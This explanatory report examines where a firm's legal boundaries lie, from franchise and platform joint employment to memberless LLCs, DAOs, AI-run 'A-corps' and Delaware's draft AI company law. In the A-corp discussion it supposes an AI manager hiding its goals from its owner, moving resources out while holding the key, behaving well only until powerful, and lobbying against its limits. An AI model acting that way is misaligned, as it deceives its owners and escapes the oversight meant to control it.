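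| Whom can a regulator fine if the baking company mishandles customers' data? | the baking company |
| Whose sales determine the maximum fine? | all three |
| Who owes the flour mill £80,000? | the baking company |

A single boundary around the firm doesn't easily explain both whom the café can sue and how large the fine can be. If the firm is everything the owner controls, the law could attach different consequences to different parts of it. But control doesn't explain why the café can't sue the boat company, which the holding company controls as fully as the bakery. If the bakery and the boat company are two firms with one owner, it is hard to explain why boat sales raise the maximum fine for the bakery's mistake.

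The law gives a firm several boundaries, based on the same few facts: who is registered as the debtor or the person responsible for the data, who controls whom, and which business the dispute concerns. Each rule combines these facts differently because it addresses a different harm. The cartel rule addresses lost competition, so it depends on who could have competed, while the mill's claim is about credit and depends on whom the mill agreed to supply.

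## Who the employer is in franchises, subcontracting and platforms

Burger King used to bar its franchisees, the local owners who run restaurants under its name, from hiring one another's workers. When workers sued under the Sherman Act, Burger King argued that it and its franchisees were a single firm and so couldn't conspire. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Arrington v. Burger King Worldwide* (2022), because the owners would otherwise have competed for staff. If Burger King had won, it could have defeated the hiring-ban claim by counting as one firm with its franchisees, while still counting as a separate firm when their workers claimed unpaid overtime.

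An employer has legal duties, such as paying the minimum wage and bargaining with a union. The employer is usually the company that hired the worker, but identifying it is harder when a second company makes many of the decisions about the work.

### Control without a payroll

The Haynes family ran eight McDonald's restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area as a franchisee. McDonald's gave the family detailed operating standards, trained its managers, sent consultants to check the restaurants and required it to use McDonald's software for some tasks. The family also chose to use the software for schedules and pay. The program counted a whole overnight shift on the day it began. Workers said this hid some of their overtime. In *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled that McDonald's wasn't the workers' employer under California law. The family hired, supervised and paid the workers,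 and the judges thought McDonald's used its power mainly to protect the quality of its brand. McDonald's has the most power over the franchisee, because it can end the franchise and usually controls the site.

Amazon delivers many of its packages through small companies that it calls Delivery Service Partners. In 2024 these companies had more than 275,000 drivers, according to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer of subcontracted delivery*. The Teamsters union says that Amazon sets the drivers' routes and delivery targets and monitors their performance. One partner, Battle-Tested Strategies, worked out of an Amazon warehouse in Palmdale, California. In 2023 its drivers joined the Teamsters, and its owner, Johnathon Ervin, recognized the union. Amazon cut the company's routes that May and ended its contract in June. Amazon denies that the union was the reason. It told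 FreightWaves that Battle-Tested Strategies had used vehicles with faulty brakes and failed to pay its insurer (*Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer*).

Uber's drivers supply their own cars, choose their hours and may drive for competitors. But British courts found that in London, Uber set the fares, hid the destination until the passenger was in the car, and logged drivers out of the app if they refused too many trips. Passengers rated the drivers, and Uber could drop those with low scores. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

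### Reserved and exercised control

American labor law allows two separate companies to be joint employers of the same worker. A union can then require both to bargain. How much control the second company must have to count as an employer has been in dispute for years.

A company has reserved control if it has the right to decide something about the workers, whether or not it ever does so. It exercises control when it makes the decision. Suppose the bakery replaces its four contractors with drivers employed by a courier company, under a contract that lets the bakery set their hours. The bakery has reserved control even if it leaves the hours to the courier company for ten years. It exercises control when it changes a shift. That control is direct if the bakery gives the order to the driver, and indirect if it gives the order through the courier company.

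Economic Policy Institute's *NLRB reinstates 2020 joint employer rule that will make it harder for* recounts that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces union rights, used a narrow definition of a joint employer for decades. The NLRB broadened it in *Browning-Ferris* (2015), a case about a recycling plant in Milpitas, California. A staffing company employed the people who sorted the waste, but Browning-Ferris capped their pay and could reject any of them. The NLRB ruled 3–2 that indirect control over workers counted toward joint-employer status, and so did a right to control them, even if unused. In 2018 an appeals court largely accepted this, but told the agency to distinguish control over workers' terms of employment from the instructions that any customer gives a contractor.

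Presidents appoint the NLRB's members, and the joint-employer test has changed from one administration to the next. A 2020 rule again required control to be direct and exercised. A 2023 rule made reserved or indirect control sufficient, but a federal judge in Texas vacated it in March 2024, before it took effect. In February 2026 the NLRB withdrew the 2023 rule and restored the text of the 2020 one. A company is now a joint employer only if it has and exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over at least one basic condition of the job, such as wages. Sporadic control isn't enough, according to Jackson Lewis' *NLRB Goes Back to the Employer-Friendly Future as It Reinstates Strict Joint-Employer*. The Service Employees International Union is still challenging the 2020 rule in court, according to James and Blakely's *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard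 in "Ministerial" Action* (2026).

| What the bakery does | Joint employer under the 2023 rule? | Joint employer under the 2020 rule, now in force? |
|---|---|---|
| It may set the drivers' hours but never has | yes | no |
| It regularly gets the courier company to change their hours | yes | probably not on this ground alone |
| It regularly sets their hours itself | yes | yes |

The argument for counting only control that a company has used is that companies put many powers into contracts as a precaution, and a customer that never uses them hasn't managed anyone's work. But an unused power can still affect behavior, as the fallbacks do in Grossman and Hart's model. A courier company that knows the bakery can change the hours will probably choose hours the bakery likes.

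Software makes it harder to distinguish reserved control from exercised control. Suppose a platform's program will lock out any driver whose rating falls below 4.4. No rating has fallen that far, but every driver works with the threshold in mind. One could call this reserved control because nobody has been locked out, or exercised control because the platform has already decided whom to exclude.

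In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor proposed its own joint-employer test for minimum wages and overtime. If one company supplies workers to another, officials would look at who hires and fires them, supervises their schedules or conditions, sets their pay and keeps their employment records. A power to control workers would count even if unused, but control actually exercised would weigh more, according to James, Staha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency and Clarity*. The department would therefore give unused powers more weight than the NLRB now does. McDermott's *Department of Labor proposes new joint-employer standard* notes that the proposal also expressly protects the franchise business model. A court struck down a similar rule that the department issued in 2020, and as of December 2026 the new one is still a proposal.

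The NLRB's narrower 2020 rule doesn't necessarily protect Amazon. The agency's regional director filed a complaint over Palmdale in September 2024, after the Texas judge had blocked the broader rule. According to Retail Dive, the complaint alleged that Amazon had "possessed and exercised control" over the contractor's labor relations policies, which is close to the wording of the 2020 rule.

That claim may never get a ruling. In April 2026 the NLRB's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, agreed to settle with Amazon over the union's objections, and an administrative law judge approved the deal. It entitles about 84 drivers and dispatchers to two weeks' pay each, and Amazon doesn't admit to being a joint employer. The Teamsters asked to appeal, and in October the NLRB's docket for *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc* still listed the case as open. In a September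 letter, House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats criticized this settlement and a similar one the general counsel had offered Amazon in June.

### When two companies count as one employer

Joint employment assumes that the two companies are separate. Courts use the integrated-enterprise test to decide whether the companies are really one employer. They consider whether the companies' operations are interrelated, whether the companies share managers, whether one office controls hiring, firing and other labor matters, and whether the companies have the same owner. Control of labor matters often gets the most weight.

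Whether a court treats two companies as one employer can decide whether a law applies. The main US federal law against job discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 employees. Suppose the bakery were in the United States, with 11 people at the baking company and 6 at the boat-hire company. Each company would be exempt on its own. If the owner hires, fires and manages for both, a court might combine them and count 17 employees, even though baking and boat hire have little in common.

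The Department of Labor's proposal also covers what it calls "horizontal" joint employment, when one person works for two associated companies. Someone who spends 30 hours a week baking for one and 15 renting out boats for the other gets 5 hours of overtime if the jobs count as one 45-hour week, and none if they count separately.

Some judges object to the four factors. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals judge Richard Posner wrote that affiliated companies nearly always share some management. His court would combine them in a discrimination case only if the owner had split the business to stay under the limit, the parent had ordered the discrimination, or the facts would justify piercing the veil. This test gives small businesses more certainty, but a worker has to show why the owner split the business, which is harder than showing who runs it.

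Neither version helps the workers at Palmdale or the Haynes restaurants much, because Amazon and McDonald's didn't own the companies that employed them. The workers had to argue joint employment instead.

### Contracts that call drivers independent

A claim of joint employment depends on the worker being somebody's employee, but Uber argued that its London drivers worked for themselves. Its contracts described Uber as an agent that put drivers in touch with passengers.

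In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that Uber drivers were "workers", a British category with a right to the minimum wage and paid leave but not to every protection that employees have. Rather than starting from the contract, the court looked at what happened in practice, including the fares, the ratings, the penalties for refusing trips and the way Uber kept drivers from building their own relationships with passengers. Lord Leggatt reasoned that Parliament had passed minimum wage and paid leave laws to protect people whose employers could dictate their terms, and that employers could avoid those laws if the wording of their contracts decided who was protected. The court also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and ready to accept trips, even if they had no passenger.

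This functional reading of the relationship doesn't make every driver with an app a worker. A platform that let drivers set their own fares and refuse trips freely would have a much better case that they weren't workers. In the United States, the Department of Labor finished a separate rule on contractors in November 2026. The rule revives an "economic reality" test, according to *DOL flips independent contractor switch back with new final rule* (Golden, 2026). Such tests are meant to determine whether workers depend on a company for work or are really in business for themselves.

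The European Union went further in its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which presumes that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs their work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify about one in five of their workers as independent.

Member states had to write this into national law by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 did, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), published the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, all but Lithuania,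 and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

The presumption leaves a gap when a platform uses subcontractors, because a courier can clearly be an employee without being the platform's employee. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes this problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracting would help.

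### Independent owners and lower wages

Franchisors argue that local owners are independent firms. An owner like the Haynes family invests its own money, chooses its staff, sets their wages and bears the loss if a restaurant fails. They say manuals and inspections protect customers, who expect the same burger everywhere. Franchisors also say they would offer owners less help with training or scheduling, or take over more of the decisions, if giving that help made them liable for the owners' staff.

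Much of this seems right, but bans on hiring workers from other franchisees in the chain don't fit the claim that franchisees are independent. An independent owner would want to be free to hire a good cook from the next restaurant. Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter found such bans in the contracts of 58 percent of major American franchise chains in *Theory and Evidence on Employer Collusion in the Franchise Sector* (2018).

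An independent owner can also pay workers less. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder studied this for subcontracting in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (2017). They used German social security records, which follow workers from one employer to another, to find groups of at least ten people who left a continuing business together and appeared at a contractor that provided food, cleaning, security or logistics services. These workers had probably kept the same job under a new employer. Goldschmidt and Schmieder then compared them with similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house.

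Wages in the outsourced jobs fell by about 10 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group, for much the same work. The two groups' wages had moved together beforehand, which makes it less likely that employers were outsourcing jobs already in decline. Most of the loss came from moving from a business that paid everyone well to a contractor that didn't. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also estimated that outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics accounted for about 9 percent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

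The study doesn't measure who controlled the cleaners afterwards, so it can't show that the old employer was still an employer. The contractor may be a real, separate firm, and the client's saving may depend on that separation, because it takes the cleaners off the client's pay scale. The result also doesn't apply directly to restaurants, where the franchisee's workers may never have worked for the franchisor. Krueger's *Ownership, Agency, and Wages* (1991) found that company-owned fast-food restaurants in America paid full-time crew only about 2 percent more than franchised ones, but paid assistant and shift managers about 9 percent more. Franchising therefore seems to reduce ordinary crew's pay much less than outsourcing reduced German cleaners' pay.

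### One Amazon driver

In early 2023, drivers for the contractor Battle-Tested Strategies wore Amazon uniforms, drove Amazon-branded vans and followed routes that Amazon's software had planned, but the contractor hired and paid them.

Economists who see the firm as a substitute for the market disagree about whether a woman who works for an Amazon contractor is inside Amazon. Coase would say she is partly inside, to the degree that Amazon directs her. Jensen and Meckling would see only two contracts, one between her and the contractor and another between the contractor and Amazon, and wouldn't try to place her inside or outside Amazon.

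On the asset view, a delivery driver's employment contract matters less than who controls the things she works with. Amazon controls the warehouse, the packages and the routing software, and without them the contractor that employs her has little to offer her. On this view, most of the delivery operation is therefore part of Amazon. An Uber driver is harder to classify because she owns the car while Uber owns the app.

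In the creditor's view, she is outside Amazon. If the contractor fails owing her wages, she has a claim on its assets, which may be little more than some equipment and unpaid invoices. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Backs Delivery Protection Act to Rein In Amazon* (2026) says the system is meant to shield large companies from responsibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Teamsters End Run Encouraged by the NLRB* (2024) says the partners are separate businesses that employ their own drivers. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a separate business can also shield a larger company from responsibility.

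An open-systems theorist would place the driver inside both Amazon and the contractor, because Amazon's routing decisions shape her day and the contractor decides which days she works. The group-agent view is less helpful, because having no say in forming Amazon's plans doesn't distinguish her from most of the warehouse workers Amazon employs directly.

These differences affect what to expect from New York City's proposed Delivery Protection Act, which would make companies like Amazon hire their delivery workers directly. *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union in fight over delivery* (Wuthmann, 2026) reported in November that most of the City Council supported the bill. Amazon and its allies say the bill would wipe out many small businesses. Some of the partners' owners and workers also testified against it, although Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that a coalition with ties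 to Amazon had given workers $70 in Uber vouchers for the trip.

On the asset view, the bill would make the paperwork match the control Amazon already has. On the creditor's view, it would change a good deal, because drivers could claim unpaid wages from Amazon. By Coase's reasoning, a law against buying deliveries from contractors makes the firm larger, whether or not Amazon can organize the deliveries more cheaply itself. The German wage study suggests that the drivers might earn more, but it tracked jobs leaving large employers, not jobs returning to them.

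## Companies run by software with no human members

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Luna can't own the shop because it isn't a legal person. Every company discussed so far in this report has had people behind it, even if only as shareholders. Some legal scholars think a company can continue after all those people leave.

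### Bayern's memberless LLC

The American law professor Shawn Bayern set out the best-known method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. A contract called the operating agreement determines who makes the company's decisions, and most rules in an LLC statute apply only if the agreement doesn't replace them.

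Suppose a programmer has written software that takes bread orders from cafés and books drivers to deliver them. She would proceed as follows.

1. She files the papers to form an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides, within limits she chooses. She also gives the company some money and the rights to the software.
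3. She withdraws as a member and appoints nobody in her place.

The software still has no rights of its own, but the company can own money, sign contracts and sue, and the software alone decides how it does so. Bayern argues that no legislature needs to make software a legal person, because a company, which is already one, can adopt the software's decisions as its own.

LLC statutes are written for companies that have members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can replace this rule, which isn't on the act's list of provisions that members may not change. The act also makes the operating agreement binding on the company itself, so there is still a party bound by it once every member has gone.

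Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, objected in 2019 that no legislature meant its LLC statute to do this and that courts wouldn't read it that way. His prediction is reasonable, because the 90 days seem meant for finding a new member, and a judge could easily conclude that an agreement to operate permanently without one defeats that purpose.

Bayern has a second method that doesn't depend on the 90-day rule. The programmer forms two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company always has a member, so the 90 days never begin. American corporation statutes usually stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, which prevents this kind of circular control, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule. A court might still call the arrangement a sham, but courts are reluctant to disregard properly registered companies when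 nobody has committed a fraud.

### Why states may not close the route

A state could require every LLC to have a human among its ultimate owners, but in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued that this would do little good. American states compete for company registrations because they earn fees from them, and a company can move its registration from one state to another quickly and cheaply. If 49 states banned companies controlled by software, the fiftieth could register them all, and the companies could still do business in the other states. LoPucki added that governments usually don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge.

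LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism. Unlike a criminal gang, a company run by software has no members whom the police can arrest, frighten or turn into informers.

The argument about competition is stronger than the argument about crime. A criminal program could use an ordinary shell company and a hired nominee instead of a legal entity with no members. Congress could override the states, and LoPucki's reasoning suggests it would have to, but companies could then register abroad.

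### Groups that never registered

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, also relies on software, but it usually has many human members and no legal form. Programs on a blockchain hold its funds and carry out its decisions, and people vote with tokens they can buy and sell. Some founders hoped that a group with no office, directors or registration would be beyond the reach of the law.

The founders of bZeroX, a company that ran software for leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies, handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) in 2021. One of them told the community that regulators would then have nobody they could order to comply. The US regulator of such trading, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), fined the founders and sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the group's website and a post on its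 online forum.

A federal judge in California agreed with the CFTC in December 2022 that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, the legal category for an informal club. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website taken down. The CFTC counted token holders who had voted on the DAO's business as members. One CFTC commissioner dissented, partly because this would make people liable for voting.

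Members can also be liable to private investors. Andrew Samuels bought tokens issued by Lido DAO, which pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, and sued after losing money. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another federal judge in California ruled that the DAO could plausibly be a general partnership. Under state law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never meant to be, and each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. The judge let the case continue against three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido, and dismissed the claims against a fourth that had only bought tokens. The judge was deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, so the ruling didn't establish that Lido is a partnership.

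Staying unregistered therefore left the members with less protection than the bakery's owner has. The law still treated them as a group, and their own property could be taken to pay the group's debts.

Since 2021, Wyoming has let a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as a limited liability company. Its articles of organization must state how much of its management software will handle, and a DAO managed by software can register only if someone can update that software. In 2024, Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. A DAO in this form can own property and go to court, and its members aren't liable for its debts. These laws let software carry out decisions, but they are written for organizations with members who make those decisions.

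### The algorithmic corporation

A more ambitious proposal, in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), keeps human owners but removes human managers. The paper starts with the problem of identifying AI agents. In its example, a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has connected his house to a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest blame one another, and it isn't clear how many there were.

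They divide the problem into "thin" identity, which connects each act to a human who can answer for it, and "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent itself, so that a penalty falls on whatever has the goals that led to the act. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals, punishing only one won't work either, because she can hand her property to her sister first.

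One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI agents would run it, and it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, and a transfer of ownership would take effect only when someone recorded it publicly. This would fill the gap LoPucki described. Many American states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners, and the federal register of companies' real owners currently exempts companies formed in the United States.

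Every act of an A-corp needs a digital certificate. The owner gives a secret key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other agents. If the bakery's delivery business were an A-corp, its manager might let one agent read the cafés' orders, another spend up to £100 on fuel and a third only look at maps. The fuel station's computer would verify the permission against a public register before accepting payment. It wouldn't need to check whether the agent buying fuel today is the same one that bought it yesterday.

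This draws an unusually exact boundary, because an act belongs to the company if and only if it carries a valid certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee who caused harm was acting outside his job, but an A-corp couldn't, because the law wouldn't recognize any agent inside it. The disadvantage is that anyone who steals the key can act as the company until somebody cancels the key.

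Arbel and colleagues don't think enough people would adopt the form voluntarily. A pedestrian can't check a delivery robot's certificate before it hits her, and a money launderer wouldn't want to ask for one. They propose eventually requiring AI agents to register before doing anything significant in public, and requiring businesses to check that registration, much as banks must verify their customers' identities.

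### Whether owning things makes an agent

The certificate deals with thin identity. The bolder argument, about thick identity, is that an A-corp will become a single agent with coherent goals even if nobody designs it that way.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't pursue any goal without resources, above all the computing power it runs on. In an economy of A-corps, those resources belong to the company, and whoever holds the key controls them. The keyholder will therefore give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. Suppose one copy of Claude is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another is trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. If a keyholder mistakenly gives broad permissions to an agent with conflicting goals, the two will race to spend the money and the company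 will fail. On this account, the companies that survive will be those whose powerful agents share the same goals. These companies will also respond to the threat of a lawsuit, because damages would take resources they need.

The first part is plausible, and it resembles Grossman and Hart's account of why control over assets matters. But an A-corp has an owner, who can take the money out. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that if the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner may pay out all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that an owner whose company was doing well might let the AI spend part of the earnings on its own goals, as a kind of salary. That may happen, but until it does, an AI manager with goals of its own has a reason to hide them from the owner, or to move resources out of the company while it still holds the key.

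The argument also requires selection to be more precise than it is. Selection removes companies that run out of money, and those aren't always the incoherent ones. A human company whose sales and production departments have conflicting goals can survive for decades if it owns a good patent. An A-corp with a valuable license might do the same.

A small company may respond badly to liability even if it is perfectly coherent. Suppose an A-corp has £50,000 and can earn another £30,000 by skipping safety checks on its vans, with a one in ten chance of causing an injury that costs £2 million. The expected harm is £200,000, nearly seven times the gain, but the company can't lose more than it has. If it skips the checks, it has a 90 percent chance of ending with £80,000 and a 10 percent chance of ending with nothing. That averages £72,000, compared with the £50,000 it would have if it did the checks.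 Limited liability is known to leave accident victims exposed in this way, and a rational AI manager would exploit this weakness more consistently than a tired human one.

An AI could also put each risky job in a separate A-corp, much as William Carlton split his taxis among separate companies. Arbel and colleagues answer that having to register and fund each company would discourage this, and that splitting up would interfere with the work. How much the funding requirement would discourage it depends on how much capital the law demands, which they leave open. They favor limited liability as the starting point but would let courts pierce the veil more readily, or even abolish the limit for A-corps, if experience showed a need.

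Researchers could test the main claim without waiting for new laws. They could give some teams of AI agents with different instructions a shared budget and a system of permissions, give other teams the same jobs without either, and see whether agents with the same goals end up controlling access. They would also need to check whether a threatened fine changes what the whole team does.

#### Three objections they answer

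Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can deter AI agents whether or not the agents have feelings. They are answering the objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and disappointment, which AI agents may not. Their argument relies only on how agents behave. If an agent acts to bring about a goal, and a fine would make the goal harder to reach, the agent will tend to avoid the fine. This seems right, though an agent that pursues its goals erratically won't be deterred reliably.

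Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to, and that an A-corp would help it become powerful. They answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is safer for the AI to hold them where courts can see and confiscate them. An AI with a lawful way to get richer also has more to lose by breaking the rules, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to help stop it if it did. The weak point in this answer is confiscation, because the law can seize a company's assets only while the people enforcing it are stronger than the company.

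The last objection is that A-corps could gradually come to own much of the economy and leave people with little power. One reply is that the returns from automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments can tax A-corps and share the money. People would still vote and could bar AI from critical industries. However, American companies already have a constitutional right to spend money on political speech. If that right extended to A-corps, AI managers could spend the companies' money opposing the taxes and limits that this reply relies on.

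### Delaware's draft

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, may become the first state to try something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager is an AI agent that works without routine human supervision.

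An AIC would have exactly one member and would dissolve if it had none, whatever its operating agreement said. It also couldn't be the member of another AIC. These rules block both of Bayern's methods within the new form, but not completely, because the member may be an ordinary Delaware LLC. Nothing in the draft requires that LLC to have a human owner, though it must name a human representative whom the authorities can contact.

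The member would have to put in enough cash to start the company and add more whenever its capital fell short. The Delaware Secretary of State would set a minimum amount. The company would need at least that much in cash or similar holdings, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $300,000 in assets and $150,000 in debts would meet the second requirement. But if it had only $60,000 in cash or similar holdings, the member would have to add $40,000.

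The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action it took. Many legal wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended, so under the draft an AI agent is presumed to know whatever it can derive from its training and to intend the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an AIC's agent broke into another company's computers, its owner would find it hard to argue in a Delaware civil case that the break-in was unintended, although the presumption wouldn't apply to a federal hacking charge.

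#### How strong the shield is

The member generally wouldn't owe the AIC's debts. The exceptions are for a member who uses the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or who lets it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the protection is like that of any LLC.

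The shield is stronger in one respect. American courts sometimes make an owner pay because the company was merely the owner's tool or acted as the owner's agent, and the draft rules out both arguments if the AIC had adequate capital when it did the harm. But the shield may be much weaker in another respect, because the duty to top up the company's capital has no stated limit and creditors can enforce it. If the AIC in the example injures someone and owes her $1 million, its debts far exceed its assets, so the member apparently has to contribute more than $900,000. A court might read the duty more narrowly, since otherwise the shield would protect the member from very little. The legislature should specify which reading it intends.

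The draft also protects an AIC less than ordinary company law does when its owner goes bankrupt. The owner automatically stops being a member, and the AIC dissolves because it has no members left. The AIC's creditors are still paid first, but a thriving business might have to close because of its owner's unrelated losses.

#### A 30-month trial

AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months, in which each test could run for up to 24 months. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would choose the participants. It could exempt them from particular state rules if the agency in charge of each rule agreed, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. Nobody could appeal its decisions to a court. Officials could suspend a test immediately, and each applicant would have to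 swear that it could shut its agent down.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose that it was a temporary test and that the state didn't endorse it. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Taken literally, an AIC bakery could supply a café that was a company but couldn't sell a croissant to a passerby, though it could still injure one in a traffic accident.

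#### The arguments for and against

Supporters mainly argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by John Nay, head of the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argues that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives victims something to sue. They expect the activity to move abroad or to anonymous networks if there is no careful American version of this legal identity. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, so Nay has a business interest in it.

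The state also has an interest, because company taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be a huge benefit. This is the competition for filings that LoPucki warned about. But Delaware's draft is stricter than its existing LLC law, which doesn't require minimum capital or a record of every action, so competition hasn't produced the loosest possible rule.

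Critics have concentrated on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it looked too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn points to secrecy, since the draft would exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law many records that participants give the state. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

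On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. TechSpot reports that Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

The supporters are probably right that a known company with cash is a better defendant than an anonymous program. But the trial is voluntary, and somebody who wants to run an anonymous program won't apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The results will therefore mostly describe careful operators.

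As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft proposal in the legislature. A state representative who worked on it told Spotlight Delaware that legislators wouldn't consider it until 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022, Idaho prohibited granting personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI.

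None of these laws clearly prevents what Bayern describes. The legal person in a memberless LLC is the company, not the AI, and these states still recognize companies. The laws would matter if somebody asked a court to let an AI own property in its own name.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would deny AI personhood and go further, forbidding an AI system to own property or to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. That would rule out an Ohio version of the AIC. Delaware's draft, by contrast, counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to a company's manager.

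Ohio might still have to deal with AICs from Delaware. The Supreme Court held in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a company from one state may make contracts in another unless the second state forbids it. Ohio could try to forbid such contracts, but the Constitution now limits how far a state can obstruct out-of-state business.

### What is inside an empty company

Suppose the programmer's delivery company works as Bayern intended. It has £40,000 in the bank and no members or staff. Its software takes orders from cafés, books independent drivers and pays for its own computing. It owes the drivers £5,000. A rival's AI agent breaks in and takes £38,000.

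The theft leaves the drivers £3,000 short, so on the creditors' view it crosses a boundary that matters. Entity shielding is less important here than usual, because there are no owners whose personal creditors might claim the company's money. The company resembles a charity in having no owners, but it has no purpose beyond what the software pursues.

Coase would probably call the software-run delivery company a firm, since it organizes deliveries that the cafés would otherwise arrange themselves. Jensen and Meckling would see its contracts with cafés and drivers and ask which of them had lost something. An open-systems theorist would ask whether the company keeps itself going. On this view, it does if the software renews the registration, replaces drivers who leave and turns away fraudulent orders, and it makes no difference that the company has no human members.

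The asset view is harder to apply here. It defines a firm by who controls the assets, and the programmer has given up control. The software controls how the money is used, but if it runs on a model rented from a supplier, the supplier can change or withdraw that model, and so may in practice be the closest thing the company has to an owner.

Software that tracks orders and acts to fill them could meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency, but it wouldn't make the company a group agent, because there is no group. An A-corp run by many AI agents with different information might come closer to being one if its decisions followed from a procedure and didn't just repeat what the keyholder wanted. On List's view, neither company would matter morally for its own sake unless something in it was conscious. Whether the AI was conscious wouldn't depend on its belonging to a company.

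Suppose instead that there was no theft. The company has paid the drivers, the cafés have moved to another service, the software has stopped, and £35,000 remains in the bank. Taking it would still be theft, but it is hard to name anyone who would be worse off. The public may have the best claim, since the state commonly takes over property left without an owner.

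## Which boundary rules for AI should use

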